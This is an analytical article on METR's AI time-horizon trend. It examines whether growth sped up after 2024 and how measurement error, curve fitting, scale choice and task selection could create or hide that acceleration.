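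For METR's horizons, the test first fits each curve to the models released up to January 2024 and measures its prediction errors on later models. It then adds one model to the fit and repeats the process. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves by their errors over the following six months. To check how fragile the ranking was, it repeatedly removed data points and counted a curve among the best if it overtook the leader in at least 5% of these trials. The test penalises overfitting, because a curve that fits noise will predict later models badly.

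Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress sped up rather than following a single line from 2023 onward. Across those three, the best fit was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single line fitted best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers have not trained models for WeirdML's restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably.

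The speed-up is thus well supported for programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, but its shape is less certain. Several superexponential curves predicted almost as well as the pair of lines on each individual measure, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. The pair of lines also benefits from hindsight that no forecaster had in early 2024, because analysts divided the models into two kinds after the second kind had done well. That division isn't clean either, because developers began to use more computing power per answer and more reinforcement learning within the same few months.

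If the two-line fit is right, growth has been exponential since the change, at a faster rate than before, and part of the 2024 gain was a single jump. A line fitted across that jump overstates the steady growth rate.

### Why a trend break resembles a smooth bend

An abrupt change in growth rate and a steady acceleration can produce nearly the same task horizons. Suppose the doubling time is 7 months for two years, then abruptly falls to 3.5 months for the next two. The best-fitting quadratic curve, which bends steadily throughout, is never more than a factor of 1.25 away from this path, well within the twofold error of a single measurement. The gap is largest at the moment of the change, but only a few models were released near any one date, so there are few data points where the two patterns differ most.

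Beyond the data, the line after the corner stays straight while the quadratic keeps steepening, so curves with almost equal scores give dates years apart. Because this gap takes time to grow, Epoch AI's six-month predictions distinguished acceleration from no acceleration much better than one kind of acceleration from another.

The scale of task lengths may exaggerate the supposed break in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that TH1.1 tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than those that take 2 minutes, so models could cross that range quickly. The best horizon on TH1.1 was 3.6 minutes in November 2023 and an hour in February 2025, so the frontier moved through this range just when the break appeared. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. An easy range would also explain only a temporary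 speed-up, but the fast pace continued after horizons had passed 30 minutes.

Repeated breaks in the trend would make exponential and superexponential growth even harder to tell apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a November 2026 METR assessment which found that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval about 1.3 to 3 times). This estimate rests on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on one company's models, so it doesn't establish a second break in time horizons. If the time-horizon trend did break again every year or two, each time to a faster pace, growth would be superexponential, in small steps, and a forecaster who assumed that the latest pace would last would underestimate growth every time.

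### How much data it takes to see a bend

The two curves below illustrate how long superexponential growth can look exponential. Both start with a doubling time of 3.6 months, which stays constant in one and shrinks by 10% with each doubling in the other.

| Months | Growth, constant doubling time | Growth, each doubling 10% shorter | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold | 1.05 |
| 9.8 | 6.5-fold | 8-fold | 1.2 |
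| 12 | 10-fold | 14-fold | 1.4 |
| 15.3 | 19-fold | 38-fold | 2 |
| 18 | 32-fold | 96-fold | 3 |
| 24 | 100-fold | 1,400-fold | 14 |

After doubling three times, the faster curve is only 1.2 times as high as the other. It takes about 15 months to become twice as high, by which point the gap equals the error in a single measurement.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes the analyst knows the starting pace. In practice the analyst estimates the pace from the same readings, and a steeper straight line can fit most of the bend. The best straight line through the first 18 months of the faster curve has a doubling time of about 2.8 months and stays within a factor of 1.3 of the curve over that period. Someone looking at this plot could reasonably report steady exponential growth, only faster than before.

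Fitting a curve to many models helps because their independent errors partly cancel. Suppose METR tested models at even intervals over those 18 months, and each reading had an independent error of up to a factor of two in either direction. METR would need about 30 readings for the measured bend to average two standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even then, random error would leave the bend below that threshold about half the time.

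The number of readings needed is probably lower, because the readings share much of their error. An unusually easy suite, for example, shifts the whole curve without bending it. If the error unique to each reading were only a factor of 1.4, seven or eight readings would be enough. Errors that affect only the strongest models don't cancel in this way. Mistakes in the lengths of the hardest tasks, or a change of suite partway through, can bend or straighten the curve.

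Observing for longer helps even more than adding measurements. Over 24 months instead of 18, about five measurements with independent errors would reveal the same bend, because by then the superexponential curve is so steep that no straight line can fit both ends.

The same arithmetic, applied to the record since 2024, counts against doubling times shrinking by as much as 10% with each doubling. On TH1.1, the time horizon grew twelvefold from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging 80 days per doubling, and twelvefold again from there to Opus 4.6, averaging 97 days. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the second increase would have averaged about 55 days per doubling. That is just below the range of 57 to 144 days allowed by the uncertainty in the Opus 4.6 estimate, although errors in the other two estimates widen the range somewhat. If each doubling had taken 5%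 less time, the average would have been about 67 days, which is within the range.

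## How measurement error and the choice of scale affect the trend

Measurement error bends the growth curve only when it is larger at some task lengths than at others. Most known errors of this kind inflate the horizons of the strongest models, which makes recent growth look faster than it was but hardly changes the long-run doubling time. The choice of scale is a more basic problem, because a curve that bends upward when ability is measured in hours of human work can be straight on another reasonable measure.

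### Errors that shift the line and errors that bend it

Suppose METR records tasks of true length t as taking e(t) times as long as they really do. A model with a true horizon of H then gets a measured horizon of e(H) × H, and on the logarithmic plot

log₂(measured horizon) = log₂ H + log₂ e(H)

If e is the same at every length, the last term is a constant, so the whole line moves up or down and the doubling time stays the same. Many of METR's conventions have roughly this effect. According to its January 2026 note on the limits of the method, METR would get times about 25% longer if it used the ordinary average of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean, and shorter times if it hired top engineers. METR also thinks its times are probably too long generally, because the people it hires are new to each project.

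If the error e grows by the same proportion with every doubling of task length, the line stays straight but is steeper than the true trend. For example, if e rises by 10% with each doubling, the measured doubling time is about 12% too short. The line bends only if that proportion changes from one doubling to the next. In the example below, the true horizon doubles every four months.

| Month | True horizon | Measured, all tasks 1.5 times too long | Measured, only tasks above 4 hours too long |
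|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1.5 hours | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 hours | 3 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours |

In the last column, the evaluator has the right times for tasks of up to four hours but records 8-hour tasks as 12 hours and 16-hour tasks as 36. The doubling time seems to fall from 4 months to 2.5, although the models are still improving at the same rate. This false acceleration lasts only if the error keeps growing. If the evaluator overestimated every task above four hours by the same factor of 1.5, the measured horizon would jump once, from 4 to 12 hours, and then go back to doubling every four months.

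The January note argues that even such errors would hardly affect the long-run doubling time, because METR's longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as its shortest, a range of 13 doublings. Overestimating the longest tasks twofold relative to the shortest would add one false doubling to those 13, making the doubling time about 7% too short. But the note also reports a caveat from Tom Cunningham, another METR researcher, that because most of the longer tasks have no human baselines, a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

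A single false doubling distorts the trend more over a shorter period. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon went from 1 hour to 12, which is about 3.6 doublings at 97 days each. If one of those doublings was measurement error, the real pace was about 135 days per doubling. Opus 4.6's estimate also depends on the least reliable part of the suite, the tasks of eight hours or more. METR had baselines for only 5 of the 31 tasks of that length in TH1.1.

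### Noise in the human times

Alexander Barry's March 2026 study for METR estimated the size of this unreliability. Using tasks that several people had completed, Barry estimated that 80% of individual attempt times fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Barry also checked researchers' advance estimates, using tasks that had both an estimate and a successful baseline, and found that about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of four.

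Random errors in recorded task times become systematic among the longest tasks. Some tasks are in this group only because someone overestimated them, so the group's recorded times are too long on average. This inflates 50% horizons that are close to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

Barry tried two corrections. The first treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered the horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%. Some of those models still had horizons above eight hours, so a few greatly overestimated task lengths can't fully explain the high estimates. The second, SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), adds extra noise to the task lengths, records how the horizons change, and extrapolates back to estimate the horizons without noise. It lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but made no substantial difference to the 50% horizons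 of models older than Opus 4.5.

This kind of error creates false acceleration, but its size is very uncertain. When Barry added about as much noise as the data already contain, Opus 4.6's horizon sometimes stayed the same and sometimes more than doubled. Barry could not rule out any correction between zero and a 60% reduction.

### How the fitted curve treats the strongest models

TH1.1 has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so little data constrains the right-hand side of a strong model's success curve. The point where the curve crosses 50% therefore depends partly on how the model did on very easy tasks. The logistic formula predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so the fitting method penalises any failure heavily. One failure where the predicted chance of success was 99.9% adds as much penalty as ten results where it was 50%. A flatter curve avoids such penalties but lowers the 80%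 horizon and raises the 50% horizon.

Barry demonstrated the problem by changing Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved record lowered the model's 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and almost doubled its 80% horizon, to over 2 hours.

The regularization mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a similar effect. METR's software penalized steep curves strongly enough to flatten all of them. This tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak models and raise those of strong ones, which made the trend steeper than it should have been. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

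Barry also fitted about ten other curves to the same results. One gave all models the same slope, another capped the chance of success at 99.5%, and several dropped the logistic formula. Among the reasonable curves, estimates for Opus 4.6 differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and two for the 80% horizon. Estimates for other models generally varied less. Barry compared the curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting each model's results on it. The curve with a shared slope gave the most accurate predictions, which suggests that estimating a separate slope for each model adds more noise than information. The choice of curve affects the overall trend less than it affects the latest estimates. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, noted that many different success curves still produce exponential growth in horizons.

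Removing the public tasks had an even bigger effect on Opus 4.6, cutting its horizon by 40%, while most models' horizons changed by 5 to 10%. The instructions and solutions of these 34 tasks, out of 228, are available online, so a model could have seen the answers in training. Nearly all of Opus 4.6's drop came from the research-engineering tasks in RE-Bench. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50% of its runs, while Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the RE-Bench ones. Barry suspects that the drop only shows how much a handful of tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon.

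The table shows Barry's results for Opus 4.6 and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet that each would imply. The doubling times assume a fixed horizon of one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet because these changes affect older models much less.

| Change to the analysis | Opus 4.6's horizon | Days per doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 hours | 97 |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | 10–11 hours | about 103 |
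| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours | 110 |
| Largest reduction from another reasonable curve | about 8 hours | about 117 |
| Correction for noise in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 119 |
| Public tasks removed | 7 hours 11 minutes | 122 |
| Public tasks removed and noise corrected | 5 hours 20 minutes | 144 |

Every correction slows the growth measured over the last year of the TH1.1 record. During the previous twelvefold increase, from GPT-4o to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, horizons doubled every 80 days, so the corrections weaken the case that doubling times were still getting shorter in early 2026. They don't prove a slowdown, since the corrected horizons are all within METR's published interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

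Longer tasks with proper baselines would settle much of this, but they are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Neither figure includes the work of designing the tasks. As horizons get longer, measurements rely more on estimated task lengths, which are noisier than baselines.

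### Why the doubling time changes so little

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people shifted them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

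This is compatible with Barry's results. An error that multiplies all horizons by about the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. Even with the 28 to 47% range for failed attempts, giving the oldest models the smallest increase and the newest the largest would add only a fifth of a doubling to the measured growth between them.

A fitted doubling time is also an average over many models, so an error in the newest one barely affects it. If ten models were released at even intervals over two years and their horizons doubled every 89 days, lowering the last horizon by 36%, as Barry's noise correction does for Opus 4.6, would lengthen the fitted doubling time by only 4%. But it would remove about 70% of the growth between the last two models, where an analyst would look for acceleration. An average doubling time can therefore be robust to measurement error without showing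 whether the doubling time has been changing.

METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people. If so, the recorded times for hard tasks are too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the measured trend is less steep than it would be if the same people had done every task. This bias would hide acceleration, whereas the noise in long tasks exaggerates it. ErnestScribbler could not test for the bias and asked METR for the data needed to do so.

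### The dispute over 80% horizons

Horizons at an 80% success rate depend even more on the choice of formula. In METR's model, the 80% horizon follows directly from the 50% horizon h and the slope β:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If all models share one slope, as in the version that predicted best, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model, so the two trends have the same doubling time. The slower growth of the 80% horizon on TH1.1 appears only when each model has its own slope, so it is weak evidence that reliability is improving more slowly than the ability to complete long tasks.

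The large gap between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons may also be partly an artefact. After the regularization fix, its 50% horizon was about ten times its 80% horizon of 1 hour and 10 minutes. Barry's noise correction raises the 80% horizon to 1 hour and 16 minutes and lowers the 50% horizon. This reduces the ratio to six, which is within the range for the models in METR's original study.

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* gives 80% horizons that are ten times lower, while Barry's alternative curves mostly raise them, by up to 100% for recent models. Such comparisons are ambiguous partly because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. A model's 80% horizon is longer when defined by its chance of success on a task of typical difficulty than on a task picked at random, because some of the random tasks will be unusually hard.

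Forecasters have already used 80% horizons to argue about the shape of growth. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. A commenter called it strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress in which the 80% horizon reaches four hours by the end of 2025. Barry's alternative curves would at most double the 25 minutes, which is still far below four hours. The forecast was too high on any of these methods, but its curve could still have the right shape.

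Horizons at even higher success rates cannot be measured yet. METR estimates in its January note that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with errors in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model would get a 99% horizon of zero.

### A range where longer tasks are barely harder

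Even with perfectly accurate times, doubling a task's length need not make it harder by the same amount everywhere on the scale. METR's formula assumes that it does. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve f, shared by all 26 AI models in their data:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is zero at a 50% chance and rises without limit as the chance approaches 100%. α is the AI model's ability, and f converts the time a task takes humans into difficulty. The best-fitting f is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

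Nguyen and Fithian compared their estimates with those of the shared-slope version on tasks held out of the fit, and theirs did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from models of GPT-4's generation, with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these models, the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals.

Suppose a model's ability rises by one unit every four months. Each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty, except in a flat range from 2 to 30 minutes, which adds only one unit in total. The model's horizon doubles every four months until it reaches 2 minutes. It then doubles almost four times in the next four months, about once a month, before returning to one doubling every four months. A plot of horizons would show a burst of progress even though ability had improved steadily.

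The best models' horizons were in this flat range from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, until around the end of 2024. METR fits one smooth curve to a model's results at all task lengths, which averages away most of the range's effect. Nguyen and Fithian plotted the abilities α from their own statistical model, after shifting and stretching them to fit METR's scale, and got almost the same picture as METR's horizons (R² = 0.996). Because the two plots match so closely, the 2024 speed-up can't be mainly a product of the flat range. The match also suggests that METR's plot may be closer to a general ability score, expressed in minutes, than to the exact task length at which each model succeeds half the time.

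Future measurements may be more vulnerable, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those in TH1.1. If tasks that take a person a week are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two days, horizons will rise quickly through that range even if ability doesn't accelerate. Horizons will stall if difficulty rises steeply there, even while ability keeps improving.

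### Capability has no equal units

Lewis (2026) objects more broadly in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has equal units. A one-degree rise in temperature is the same amount of warming anywhere on the Celsius scale, but a one-point rise in an exam score need not be the same gain in ability. A student who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 4, but not 50% better. Similarly, a test can rank models without showing how far apart they are, and claims about acceleration depend on those distances.

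On METR's tasks, the horizon grows almost exponentially with the percentage of tasks solved, and about doubles with each additional 6 percentage points. The same results therefore look like modest, fairly steady progress if the vertical axis shows that percentage and like an explosion if it shows hours. Lewis argues that taking hours literally as units of capability leads to absurd conclusions. METR's horizons for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are 293 and 719 minutes, so the 426 minutes gained in one model update would count as a bigger advance than everything from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5.

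Lewis suggests that the exponential trend comes from how long people take to do tasks rather than from AI. The time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder relative to their ability. A child might take a little longer than an adult to do a multiplication, but a non-mathematician might need weeks of study to answer a question that a mathematics doctoral student could answer quickly. If human task times do grow this way, steady improvement in AI ability would produce exponential growth in horizons.

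This account would make exponential growth unremarkable, but it does not explain why the doubling time got shorter around 2024. Lewis separately attributes that change to the mix of tasks in METR's suite, which combines very short, single-step tasks with longer ones that have many steps. Small differences in ability have larger effects on the longer tasks. For a task with 100 steps that must all go right, raising the success rate per step from 99% to 99.5% raises the chance of finishing from 37% to 61%. Steady progress would therefore raise scores faster once models had mastered the single steps and moved on to the longer tasks.

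Barry found that leaving out the single-step tasks changed the horizons by less than 10%, so combining the two kinds of task can't account for much of the speed-up among models from GPT-4 onward. It could still explain part of the contrast with 2019 to 2022, when METR had to rely on the single-step tasks.

Lewis also doubts that the Epoch Capabilities Index independently confirms the acceleration, because test developers introduced many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning in 2024. These tests separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones, and they measure what reasoning models are good at. WeirdML, which is a single test throughout, shows no acceleration. This fits Lewis's explanation as well as it fits Epoch AI's, which is that AI developers have not focused their training on WeirdML. Lewis describes the evidence for a shared artefact as far from conclusive.

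### Measuring horizons against human success rates

Because people also fail more often on longer tasks, the human-relative horizon proposed in *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* is the length at which a model's success rate falls to that of METR's human participants. Write the log-odds of success as a − b log₂ t for the model and a_H − b_H log₂ t for people, with t in minutes. The two are equal when

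log₂ t = (a − a_H) / (b − b_H)

When the model's success falls more steeply with task length than people's does, b is larger than b_H and the lines cross at a finite length. As b approaches b_H, the denominator shrinks towards zero and the horizon goes to infinity. The table uses invented values (a = 4, a_H = 2.5 and b_H = 0.3) to show how quickly this happens.

| Model's slope b | 50% horizon | Human-relative horizon |
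|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1.7 hours | 32 minutes |
| 0.50 | 4.3 hours | 3 hours |
| 0.40 | 17 hours | 546 hours |
| 0.35 | 46 hours | about 2,000 years |
| 0.30 | 172 hours | infinite |

The last two models differ by less than a factor of four on METR's measure. On the human-relative measure, one has a horizon of about 2,000 years and the other's is infinite. An infinite horizon only means that the model's fitted success rate stays above people's at every task length, including untested lengths. Both success rates could be close to zero.

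The proposal's author calculated a human-relative horizon of 444 billion minutes for Opus 4.5, around 840,000 years, and warned against taking the number seriously. Assuming better-paid participants would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the same calculation gives 35.9 minutes. That assumption moves the projected date at which AI catches up with people only from early to late 2026. The author considers that date more informative than the horizon.

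Hyperbolic growth on this measure requires the models' slopes to keep moving towards the human slope, a pattern that METR's data barely support. The slopes are noisy, and the trend across all companies became statistically significant only when the author added Opus 4.5. Barry's finding that one shared slope predicts results better than separate slopes is further reason for doubt. If the models share a slope steeper than the human one, the denominator is constant, so steady gains in *a* produce exponential growth.

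### What survives a change of scale

The right change of scale can turn any steadily rising curve into any other. For example, labelling each horizon with the date when AI first reached it produces a straight line. Whether growth is superexponential therefore depends on the scale used.

Multiplying all horizons by a constant doesn't change the doubling time, and raising them all to a power k divides every doubling time by k. In both cases exponential growth stays exponential, shortening doubling times keep shortening in the same proportion, and a hyperbola reaches infinity on the same date. Nguyen and Fithian's ability scores are nearly a linear function of the logarithm of METR's horizons, so a marked bend on one scale would also appear on the other. But when horizons are plotted in plain hours, even a constant doubling time looks like acceleration.

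A sudden trend break is more robust to the choice of scale than a gradual bend. Suppose the growth rate doubles on a particular day. A smooth change of scale stretches the growth just before and just after that day by the same factor, so the rate still doubles. A false break would require the stretching to change abruptly at the level the best models had reached that day. This could happen where METR's short and long tasks join or at the edges of the flat range. An abrupt change like this would affect every developer's models at the same horizon, whatever the year, so comparing developers that reached that horizon at different times would help show whether the 2024 break was real. A gradual bend is much harder to defend, because a slight curve in the scale can create or remove it.

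The main argument for keeping human time as the scale is that it has meaning outside the test. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and METR's January note describes the horizon as the amount of continuous human work that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. For someone who wants to know when AI will complete month-long projects, human time is the right scale, whether or not equal steps on it represent equal steps in intelligence. On this view, the shortening of the doubling time since 2024 is also a real finding.

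Lewis accepts that economic value is a better anchor than abstract capability but argues that horizons track it only loosely. While the best horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR first found that AI made software developers about 20% slower and later found, with many caveats, that it made them about 20% faster. METR agrees that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work that AI can automate. Converting horizons into research speed would require data on how long people spend instructing the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and doing the remaining work themselves. Without those data, even a well-measured bend in the horizon curve would not show how much AI research was speeding up.

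## Whether the trend depends on which tasks are chosen

Horizons have grown at least exponentially in nearly every domain METR has compared, but their lengths and growth rates vary widely. The doubling time was a few months for software and mathematics and about 20 months for self-driving cars. Horizons have grown fastest on tasks that a computer can score, which are also the easiest to train on. There is much less evidence for research work that requires judgement, which a takeoff argument also depends on.

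### How the choice of tasks can bend the curve

METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems that a program can score. AI developers train their models on similar problems, because reinforcement learning needs a score. METR (2026), in its January note on the limits of the method, concedes that this is hard to avoid. Any task that a program can grade can also become a training exercise. A test that doesn't overstate the models' abilities at all would therefore have to be more realistic than the exercises developers build.

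Suppose models have a horizon of 8 minutes on every kind of task when developers start training heavily on checkable ones, and the doubling time then falls to 3.5 months on checkable tasks but stays at 7 months on the rest. Two years later, the horizon is over 15 hours on checkable tasks and less than an hour and a half on the others. The trend would break on a suite of checkable tasks but not on a suite of other tasks, and both results would be accurate for the tasks measured. The trend could also bend gradually if longer tasks were more likely to be the kind developers train on, because such tasks would make up a larger share of those near the horizon as it grew.

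This fits Epoch AI's finding that progress sped up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML, a benchmark that developers have probably not trained their models for.

Selection can also hide acceleration. METR mostly writes tasks that models can't do yet but may manage within one or two years, according to its January note. Leaving out tasks that current models already solve makes a new suite harder than the old one at the same task length, so horizons drop when the suite changes. Leaving out tasks that seem hopeless makes growth look faster, because it removes the areas where progress is slowest. Even with a modest revision, when METR replaced TH1 with TH1.1, the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days, and METR (2026) called the trend "somewhat sensitive to task composition".

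It is hard to tell from METR's own suite which properties of a task help the models. In one attempt, GPT-5.4 rated METR's longer tasks on about 25 properties, such as whether an agent can easily check its own score. The three properties expected to matter most had only small effects on whether four recent models did better than the task's length predicted, and one of these effects was the opposite of what was expected. But nearly all the tasks are automatically graded software problems, so the suite has little uncheckable work to compare with checkable work.

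### The fourteen tasks behind the growth of 2025

One criticism from late 2025 is that TH1 had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, even though the best horizon rose from about one hour to nearly five that year. METR had published descriptions of the tasks in the collection they came from. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning exercises, which developers had commercial reasons to train on anyway. A developer could therefore raise its score unintentionally by training on similar problems.

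Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results show how much a few tasks can affect a model's measured horizon. It succeeded in about 60% of its attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its horizon was just under an hour because it solved none of the six or so tasks of two to four hours, which were mostly cybersecurity puzzles. The critic suspected that Anthropic had held back on cybersecurity training for safety reasons, which would mean the low horizon partly reflected company policy.

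With 14 tasks spread evenly over two doublings of length, or seven per doubling, each additional task solved raises the horizon by roughly 10%. Solving two more through luck or targeted training would add about 22%, or five weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time, which is enough to change the ranking of two models released close together. But targeted training would have to account for all 14 tasks to produce the whole rise from one hour to four.

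The critic also showed that a model's overall success rate and an assumed slope for the success curve are enough to reproduce METR's trend, and argued that the formula makes exponential growth almost automatic. The first point is right, and METR had already found in July 2025 that horizons calculated from overall scores are usually within 25% of those from its full method. The second doesn't follow, because the formula determines how much the horizon grows with each additional success, but the date of that success depends on the models. If they had taken twice as long to solve the same tasks, the doubling time would have been twice as long.

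METR acknowledges the shortage of tasks and defends the long-run trend. According to the January note, METR preferred a few good tasks to many poor ones, and the lack of tasks longer than two hours was becoming a problem. A member of METR's team repeated the analysis with only the 32 fully private tasks, RE-Bench and the single-step tasks. The doubling time was roughly eight months, close to the original seven, but with far wider error bars. With the private tasks alone, the 2024–2025 trend implied that a one-month horizon would arrive anywhere between early 2026 and mid-2047. The reanalysis supports the trend since 2019 but doesn't help to show whether growth sped up in 2024.

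As models improved, the shortage of tasks shifted to longer ones. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that Opus 4.6 solved 94% of tasks lasting 16 minutes to about an hour, so its 98% on the 82 tasks under four minutes added almost no information. The post called for tasks of 16 hours to five days. METR's third suite has since added much longer tasks.

### Realism and the messier half of the tasks

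In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin rejects the measure altogether, partly because the tasks are unlike real work. METR's own paper, by Kwa and colleagues, lists the main differences: programs score every task, no other people or agents are involved, resources are rarely limited, a single mistake rarely causes failure, and nothing changes unless the agent changes it. The paper also breaks such differences into 16 "messiness" factors and rates each task that takes humans a minute or longer on them. No model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result.

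METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks. But METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) describes separate checks on subsets of tasks, including subsets chosen by messiness, and the trend was similar in each. Lower success and similar growth are compatible. Suppose messiness lowers the log-odds of success by m, and each doubling of task length lowers them by β. Then

log₂(messy horizon) = log₂(clean horizon) − m/β

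On METR's suite, β averages about 0.6. If messiness halves the odds of success, m is ln 2, or 0.69, and the messy horizon is 1.2 doublings below the clean one. With a four-month doubling time, the messy horizon trails the clean one by a little under five months. Messiness changes the doubling time only if it hurts newer models more or less than it hurt older ones.

The 30% figure is also old, since it comes from models whose best horizon was an hour or two. A more lasting weakness is that even the messiest tasks in the original suite were scored automatically and involved no colleagues or customers, so the comparison can't show what happens when those conditions don't hold. In follow-up work that METR summarises on its website, agents' performance fell substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on a scoring program.

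Witkin also suspects models have seen many of the answers. Of the 35 HCAST task families Witkin could identify in the original suite, 11 had public solutions and another 10 had public tasks. METR's labels for 91 of the longer tasks indicate somewhat less exposure, since 17 had public solutions and 32 were fully private. Leaked answers probably have little effect on the trend, since most models' horizons barely changed when Barry removed the public tasks from TH1.1.

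### Whose working time sets the scale

Witkin also criticizes the human baselines. METR recruited people mainly through its employees' professional networks and got about three successful attempts per HCAST task. It paid them $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work, but it also offered a bonus for the fastest success, equal to the hourly rate times the average time spent on the task. For a task that took four hours on average, the bonus was worth four hours' pay. That is a strong incentive to work quickly, but only for people who had a chance of being fastest.

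If all the times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. Kwa and colleagues similarly argue that their forecast from the trend would hold even if the absolute measurements were off by a factor of ten. Witkin replies that the factor probably varies. Experts can't do very short tasks much faster, but they might finish a long one in a fraction of the time METR recorded. If experts needed only one hour for a four-hour task but still needed four minutes for a four-minute task, the gap between the two tasks would shrink from 5.9 doublings to 3.9. If models took the same number of months to cross that gap, their doubling time would be about 50% longer.

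However, expertise could also make long tasks longer relative to short ones, which would shorten the doubling time. METR watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25 to 75% of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. Someone who already knew the setup would save a large share of the time on a short task but very little on an eight-hour one.

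SWE-bench Verified offers a partial test of whether using expert times would flatten the curve. It consists of real issues from open-source software projects, and OpenAI collected estimates of how long an engineer familiar with the code would need to fix each one. These estimates are closer to the expert times Witkin wants. METR found a doubling time of under three months on this benchmark, shorter than on its own tasks. This counts against flattening, though estimates are weaker evidence than timed attempts.

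The same estimates may exaggerate the speed of progress. Suppose an outsider needs 30 minutes to understand a project before fixing anything in it.

| | Time for an insider | Time for an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Short fix | 5 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Long fix | 4 hours | 4.5 hours |
| Doublings from short to long | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Doubling time, if models advance from one to the other in a year | 65 days | 124 days |

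For the same model progress, the doubling time is nearly twice as long on the outsider's scale, which METR uses for its own tasks. SWE-bench Verified therefore supports rapid exponential growth in software work but doesn't show whether the true doubling time is two months or four.

Witkin adds that METR's confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. ErnestScribbler has since included that uncertainty and found that it has little effect on the doubling time.

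### Other kinds of work

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (Thomas Kwa, 2025) tested whether software was an exception. It included almost no new experiments and relied on published scores from nine existing benchmarks for which human completion times could be estimated. METR fitted the usual success curve when scores for easy and hard questions were reported separately. If only an overall percentage was available, it assumed the average slope from its own task suite and calculated the horizon that would produce that percentage.

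| Kind of task | Best horizon in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software and research tasks | about 100 minutes | about 4 months since 2024 |
| Science questions, mathematics contests and competitive programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar to software |
| Tesla's self-driving software | measured differently | about 20 months |

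Every trend in the comparison was consistent with exponential or slightly superexponential growth, and none showed a slowdown. METR's tasks were near the middle of the group in both time horizon and growth rate, which is good evidence that the fast growth since 2024 isn't specific to those tasks.

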